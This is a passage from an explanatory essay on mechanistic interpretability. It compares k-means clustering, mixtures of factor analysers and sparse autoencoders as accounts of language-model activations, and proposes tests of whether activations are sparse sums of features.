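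| Llama, 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

In every row, the mixture with 1,000 regions did at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centroids, although it stores only about a third as many vectors. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lowest error throughout, but in their own figures this is not true at layer 18 of Gemma or layer 8 of Llama. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means beat the SAE by a wide margin. That may be because the SAE reconstructed massive activations badly, so this row is weak evidence about the methods in general.

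They also tested whether the region or the offset carries the information that a model uses. As in RAVEL, they swapped part of an activation between two prompts, using a mask trained on labelled examples to select the part. For this test, they trained separate, smaller mixtures on the test prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for the RAVEL facts about cities and 100 or 250 for multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice mixtures had 25 or 50 local directions per region, compared with ten in the large mixtures.

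In Gemma, they then repeated the test with only the centres available to the mask:

| Property | Centres and local directions | Centres only |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 86% |
| Language | 64% | 64% |
| Country | 60% | 59% |
| Position of the correct option | 80% | 39% |

The centres were enough for the facts about cities, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by half without the local directions. In those questions, the relevant variable is which position holds the correct answer.

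Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyser, with one centre and one set of directions for all the data, and it matched the mixture's scores on RAVEL. The same information was evidently available from a few global directions, so the mixture's scores on RAVEL don't show that a network stores a city's continent as a region. On the multiple-choice questions, the mixture reached 80% using both centres and directions, while the single analyser reached only 35% and the centres alone also fell well short.

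## What clustering results say about the linear superposition hypothesis

K-means explained 72–87% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. This result is not evidence against the linear superposition hypothesis, and a low score on another model would not be evidence for it. Both inferences rely on the expectation that sums of many features cluster badly.

In the earlier example, 50 of 16,384 features are active at strength 1, with orthonormal directions, and a codebook of 16,384 centroids can explain only about 3% of the variance. If each activation also contains one of 1,000 equally common word features at strength 12.25, the word contributes about 150 to the total variance and the other features about 50. A codebook with one centroid per word then explains 75% of the variance, or 90% if the word feature's strength is 21. The codebook still contains no information about the other 50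 features, which combine as freely as before.

Every activation in this example is a sparse sum, whatever the strength of the word. The hypothesis does not specify the relative strengths of features, so it is compatible with almost any clustering score.

Data without any features can cluster as badly as sparse sums of features, so poor clustering does not establish linear superposition. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, 16,384 centroids explain at most 3.7% of the variance. If centroids explained 3% of the variance in a dataset, that score alone could not distinguish sparse sums from noise.

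A high clustering score rules out the extreme case in which the variance is spread evenly over many freely combining features, and a low score rules out the opposite extreme, in which the activations form K tight clusters. Most versions of the linear superposition hypothesis lie between these extremes.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

An SAE rebuilds activations as sparse sums, so its success might seem like more direct evidence. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries to match the data.

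When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary entry. The fourth SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each activation.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

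The task was hard because the data had 100 dimensions, and the compressed-sensing estimate from the previous section, s log(F/s), gives about 101 for 20 active features out of 3,200. The TopK result shows that the directions could still be found, at least when the features were equally common.

The features in these data were also independent, unlike those of a real network. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features have correlations and hierarchies. A TopK SAE with 20 active entries explained 89.7% of the variance. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 active entries, which applies the limit to a whole batch instead of each activation, explained almost the same share, 89.1%. But the average similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

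Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found an even larger mismatch. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in some versions half of the features could appear only together with a "parent" feature. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full set of features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. For a typical true feature, the closest learned entry had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5–0.7. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small random batches, did not recover the full set either.

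However, these SAEs did not produce sparse codes. The true activations had between four and eight active features on average, while the learned codes had about 75 to 123 active entries. The activations have only 64 dimensions, and 64 suitable directions can reproduce any 64-dimensional vector exactly. Near-perfect reconstruction is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about SAEs that use few entries. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by setting the number of active entries to the true value.

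### Random baselines on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. One baseline had fixed random dictionary directions, but its encoder could still learn which to use. Another had a fixed random encoder and learned only its thresholds and dictionary directions. In a third, training could move the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

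The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active entries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative entry, and the editing score is RAVEL's disentanglement score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
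| Random directions | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also described 200 entries of each SAE and then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each entry. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one with directions close to random.

These baselines do surprisingly well, but no single one matched the trained SAE on everything. The headline comparison makes them look stronger than any one of them is because it takes its scores from different baselines. Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE's 0.72 for probing with 0.69 from the SAE with random directions, and its 0.72 for editing with 0.73 from the SAE with directions close to random.

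Entries that stay "close to random" can also still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is less than one chance in 10³¹⁵ that any entry can reach a given feature direction. But an entry can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. It can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the researchers raised the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the variance explained fell to 69%, but the editing score was still 0.681.

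On some of the tests, even trivial baselines also score far above zero. In Rumbelow's probing experiments at the same layer of Gemma, the best single dimension of the raw activation scored 0.652. The trained SAE scored about 0.07 higher than that, random directions scored 0.04 higher, and directions close to random scored almost no higher. An edit that changes nothing gets an editing score of 0.5, because it leaves the other facts alone but fails to change the intended one. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and all the baselines scored about 0.49–0.51, so that comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

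With three training runs per SAE, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. For the linear superposition hypothesis, the results imply that a sparse sum of largely arbitrary directions can explain more than half of the variance. A trained SAE explains 85%, but we should compare that with the baseline's share rather than with zero.

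### Random transformers

A different control leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 32 active entries and 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions. The researchers compared the trained models with three random versions:

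- the model as it was before any training;
- a model in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a model in which they did this but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that tokens start from.

Another control gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

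For each SAE they sampled 100 entries and had a language model describe what activated them. The language model was then given texts with some tokens highlighted and judged whether the highlighting fitted the description. Its accuracy was similar for trained and random models in many settings, particularly for the largest model, and close to chance for the control with inconsistent token vectors. For the smallest models, accuracy was higher for the trained version. Variance explained for the random versions was also closer to the trained model's than the control's was.

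The control suggests that the cause is the current token. As with the untrained copy of Pythia-70M, activations in a random model still depend heavily on that token, so an SAE can learn an entry for "tasks" or "papers". Participants in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of an early version of the paper, noted that such entries are the easiest to describe, since "activates on this token" is a simple rule to check. They also recalled that Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. Many of its entries responded to single tokens, and the team could not make sense of most of the others.

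Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones. For each entry, they calculated the entropy of its activation's distribution over tokens. The entropy is zero if the entry responds to a single token and higher if it responds to many. It rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had entries that responded to many tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

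### The independence assumption

SAEs can also fail because their training objective contains an assumption that the data violate. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies vision models that split an image into small patches and produce one activation per patch. The SAE's objective sums its error and sparsity penalty over patches, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the total. Minimising this total is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under the assumption that each patch's code is independent of the others.

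Patches in real images depend on their neighbours, because an object usually covers several patches. In DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Mencattini and colleagues therefore added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features. The term improved recovery of known features in 288 of 300 artificial settings, although they had generated those data with the same kind of spatial structure. On DINOv2, the features matched objects and regions better, but fine detail became less accurate. They credit Lubana and colleagues (2026) with the same criticism of SAEs for language, where neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

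This dependence is between different activations, whereas the argument against one-hot codes concerns dependence between features within one activation. K-means makes the same assumption about patches as an SAE does, since its distortion is also a sum over activations and does not change if we shuffle them. The criticism therefore gives no reason to prefer clusters to sums of features.

The usual SAE penalty also treats the features within an activation as independent, because under the same probabilistic reading, a penalty of $\lambda\sum_i z_i$ corresponds to a prior of $\prod_i e^{-\lambda z_i}$. An SAE trained this way starts from the assumption that features combine freely, so its codes are weak evidence that they do.

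### Regions or directions

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of activations should look like. Olah argues that composition is what makes networks understandable. If a representation is a sum of independent features, a researcher can study them one by one, and their number grows only in proportion to the size of the representation. Without composition, the researcher has no shortcut for studying an exponentially large space. This is a good reason to look for features that combine, and to worry if there are none, but it isn't evidence that a network has them.

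A commenter on the Pythia-70M clustering experiment argued that if meaning belongs to regions of activation space instead of its dimensions, k-means is a natural way to find those regions, and there would be nothing wrong with it outperforming SAEs. The experiment's author replied that this view of meaning would be a major departure from mainstream interpretability.

If activations are sums of features, each combination of features still occupies a region of activation space, so a list of regions would be accurate but impossibly long. The region view becomes a real alternative to linear superposition only if the number of regions that matter to the network is manageable, or if the network treats neighbouring combinations in unrelated ways.

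Shafran and colleagues propose a compromise in which each region has its own local directions. They argue that an SAE splits a multidimensional concept across many entries without recording that those entries are related. In their examples, an average of 75% of the active SAE entries had no obvious relation to the text. In their mixtures, several neighbouring regions together covered a broad concept such as emotions.

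They also steered the models with region centres, replacing an activation x with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu$, where μ is the centre and α sets how far to move. In most settings this worked better than steering with SAE entries, often scoring about twice as high for coherent text on the intended concept. But if α is one half, every feature absent from the centre loses half its strength. Scores for coherence and for the new concept do not measure how much of the original content this removes, so the result is better evidence that centres are useful than that they are the network's own units.

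Curved features raise a further difficulty for the linear hypothesis. For *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other curved shapes. The SAEs represented a shape in one of three ways, depending on how many entries an activation could use. Some gave each point on the shape its own entry, which amounts to a one-hot code for that shape. Others used a few shared entries as coordinates. Between these extremes, entries covered overlapping parts of the shape, and Goodfire found this last pattern in real models. For example, one entry responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a temperature curve.

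Goodfire concludes that straight lines are not the universal units of a network's representations, though groups of SAE entries can still reveal the curves. This finding counts against the simplest form of the linear superposition hypothesis but not against composition, because the number of combinations multiplies whatever shape the parts have. Suppose an activation is the sum of points on three independent circles, and each circle needs twelve points for adequate precision. A sum code needs 3 × 12 = 36 entries, while a one-hot code needs 12³ = 1,728, one for each combination.

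Rumbelow makes a more practical claim, that many uses of interpretability do not need a decomposition. Two examples are concept detection on *AxBench* and comparing models with different architectures. To compare two models, she takes the prompt behind a region's exemplar in one and finds which region it falls into in the other. She then looks up that second region's exemplar prompt in the first model. If this leads back to the starting region, the two regions correspond. Between Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 19% of Gemma's regions of harmful requests had a corresponding region before instruction tuning, and 44% did afterwards. For all regions together, the share fell slightly, from 34.5% to 32.4%.

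These clustering results do not contradict the linear superposition hypothesis, and Rumbelow does not claim they do. Her explanation of why regions split as they do assumes that activations are weighted sums of features. She claims that a list of regions is often good enough, which can be true even when a much shorter list of features exists.

### Tests of sparsity

Different tests bear on whether activations are sums of separate parts and on whether only a few parts are active at a time.

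The natural test for sparsity compares the activations with a Gaussian cloud of the same mean and covariance. An analyst would run k-means on both, using the same number of samples and the same values of K, the number of centroids, and plot the error on new data against log K. If the curves coincide, the covariance is enough to explain the clustering score, without assuming features or clusters. If the activations form separate clusters, their error should drop quickly until K reaches the number of clusters and then level off. If they are sums of a few similarly strong features, their error should fall more steadily, but still faster than the Gaussian's. In the earlier example with ten attributes, 16,384 centroids explained 32% of the variance, compared with at most 12% for a matching Gaussian.

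The test loses power when many features are active. A sum of many small independent parts is close to Gaussian, whatever the parts are. With 50 active features in 512 dimensions, one centroid per feature explains only about 2% of the variance, which is below the Gaussian limit of 3.7%. Similar curves would therefore not refute the hypothesis.

Heimersheim's unchecked run on random data is inconclusive for k-means, but Heap and colleagues ran a version of this test for SAEs. They generated sparse sums of 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. At the same level of variance explained, the SAEs' codes were much less sparse for the Gaussian data. The gap was smaller for GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings.

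They also passed both kinds of artificial data, sparse and Gaussian, through a small random network. Afterwards, the SAEs could describe the Gaussian data almost as sparsely as the sparse data. A random network can evidently create some sparse structure from noise. Finding that activations are sparser than a matched Gaussian would therefore show that they have structure, but not that the network learned it. To test whether it did, an analyst would have to run the same comparison on a randomised copy of the network.

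### Tests of composition

The most direct test of whether parts add up is to predict a combination from the others. Suppose we have French and English texts on medicine and law. If language and subject add up, the average activations should satisfy

$$\bar x_{\text{French medical}} \approx \bar x_{\text{French legal}} + \bar x_{\text{English medical}} - \bar x_{\text{English legal}}$$

An analyst could leave out all the French medical texts, train a k-means codebook and an SAE on the rest, and compare their errors on the texts left out. K-means should have much larger errors on these texts than on familiar combinations, while a good sum code should have about the same error on both. If the SAE also fails, either it has learned the wrong features or the network represents French medical texts in a special way. The equation can help distinguish these two explanations because it doesn't require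 a dictionary.

Bolik and colleagues' experiments with phrases such as "yellow shovel" are the closest to this so far, and they count against simple addition. But the result may reflect how SAEs divide up features, and the experiments did not test prediction of a combination missing from the training data.

The same idea works within a codebook. Rearranging the equation gives French medical minus English medical on one side and French legal minus English legal on the other, so the difference between two centroids should recur elsewhere. We can measure this with the cosine similarity between the two differences. If the true difference is Δ, each region's centroid is the average of n activations, and the total variance within a region is v, then sampling noise reduces the expected similarity from 1 to about

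$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + 2v/n}$$

For a pair of features at strength 0.3, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ is 0.18. With v = 50 and 100 activations per region, the similarity is only about 0.15 even if the features add up perfectly. It rises to about 0.95 with 10,000 activations per region, so weak features need very large regions.

The analyst must also choose the pairs before looking at the centroids, because a codebook of 2,048 regions has about 2.1 million pairs, and a search through them would find some parallel differences by chance. Rumbelow proposes subtracting neighbouring regions before labelling them, but that alone would not check whether the differences recur. Shafran and colleagues have partial evidence from their ablation, in which one global set of directions was enough for facts about cities but not for the position of a multiple-choice answer.

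### Equal bits

A fairer comparison between k-means and sum codes would match the number of bits instead of the dictionary size. For example, it takes 14 bits to describe an activation by one of 16,384 centroids, and also 14 bits to describe it as the sum of one entry from each of two 128-entry codebooks.

If activations consist of independent parts, the two small codebooks should explain almost as much variance as the large one, although they store only 256 vectors in total. In the example with ten attributes of 16 values, each small codebook could identify the value of one attribute and narrow another to one of eight pairs of values. Together they would explain about 29% of the variance, compared with 32% for the large codebook. If the activations instead formed 16,384 tight clusters with unrelated centres in 512 dimensions, the large codebook would explain nearly all the variance and the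 small ones only a few per cent.

The size of the gap would therefore show how far activations are from being sums of independent parts, but not whether those parts are sparse. A Gaussian cloud would also give a small gap, because each point is a sum of independent parts along the principal components. None of the language-model comparisons described so far controls for bits in this way.

### Effects on the model

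All of these tests analyse activations without measuring what the network does with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* ranks claims about features by strength, from a feature being present in the activations to a feature explaining the network's computation. Variance explained cannot support the strongest claims, because they require changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

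A simple first step is Rumbelow's test, which measures how well the model still predicts text when its activations are replaced with reconstructions. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their SAEs, and those with near-random directions did about as well as a fully trained basic ReLU SAE. This test is a better standard than variance explained, but passing it does not show that a dictionary has found the right parts.

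A more informative test would take the difference between two centroids and apply it in another region. An analyst could subtract the centroid for English legal texts from the one for French legal texts and add the result to activations from English medical texts. If language is a separate part that the network uses in the same way everywhere, the model should keep writing about medicine but switch to French. If the network responds to whole regions, the same vector should have different effects in different places. RAVEL does not test whether the same change works across regions, and a random baseline can match a trained SAE's score on it. Repeating the transfer test with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the direction of the centroid difference.
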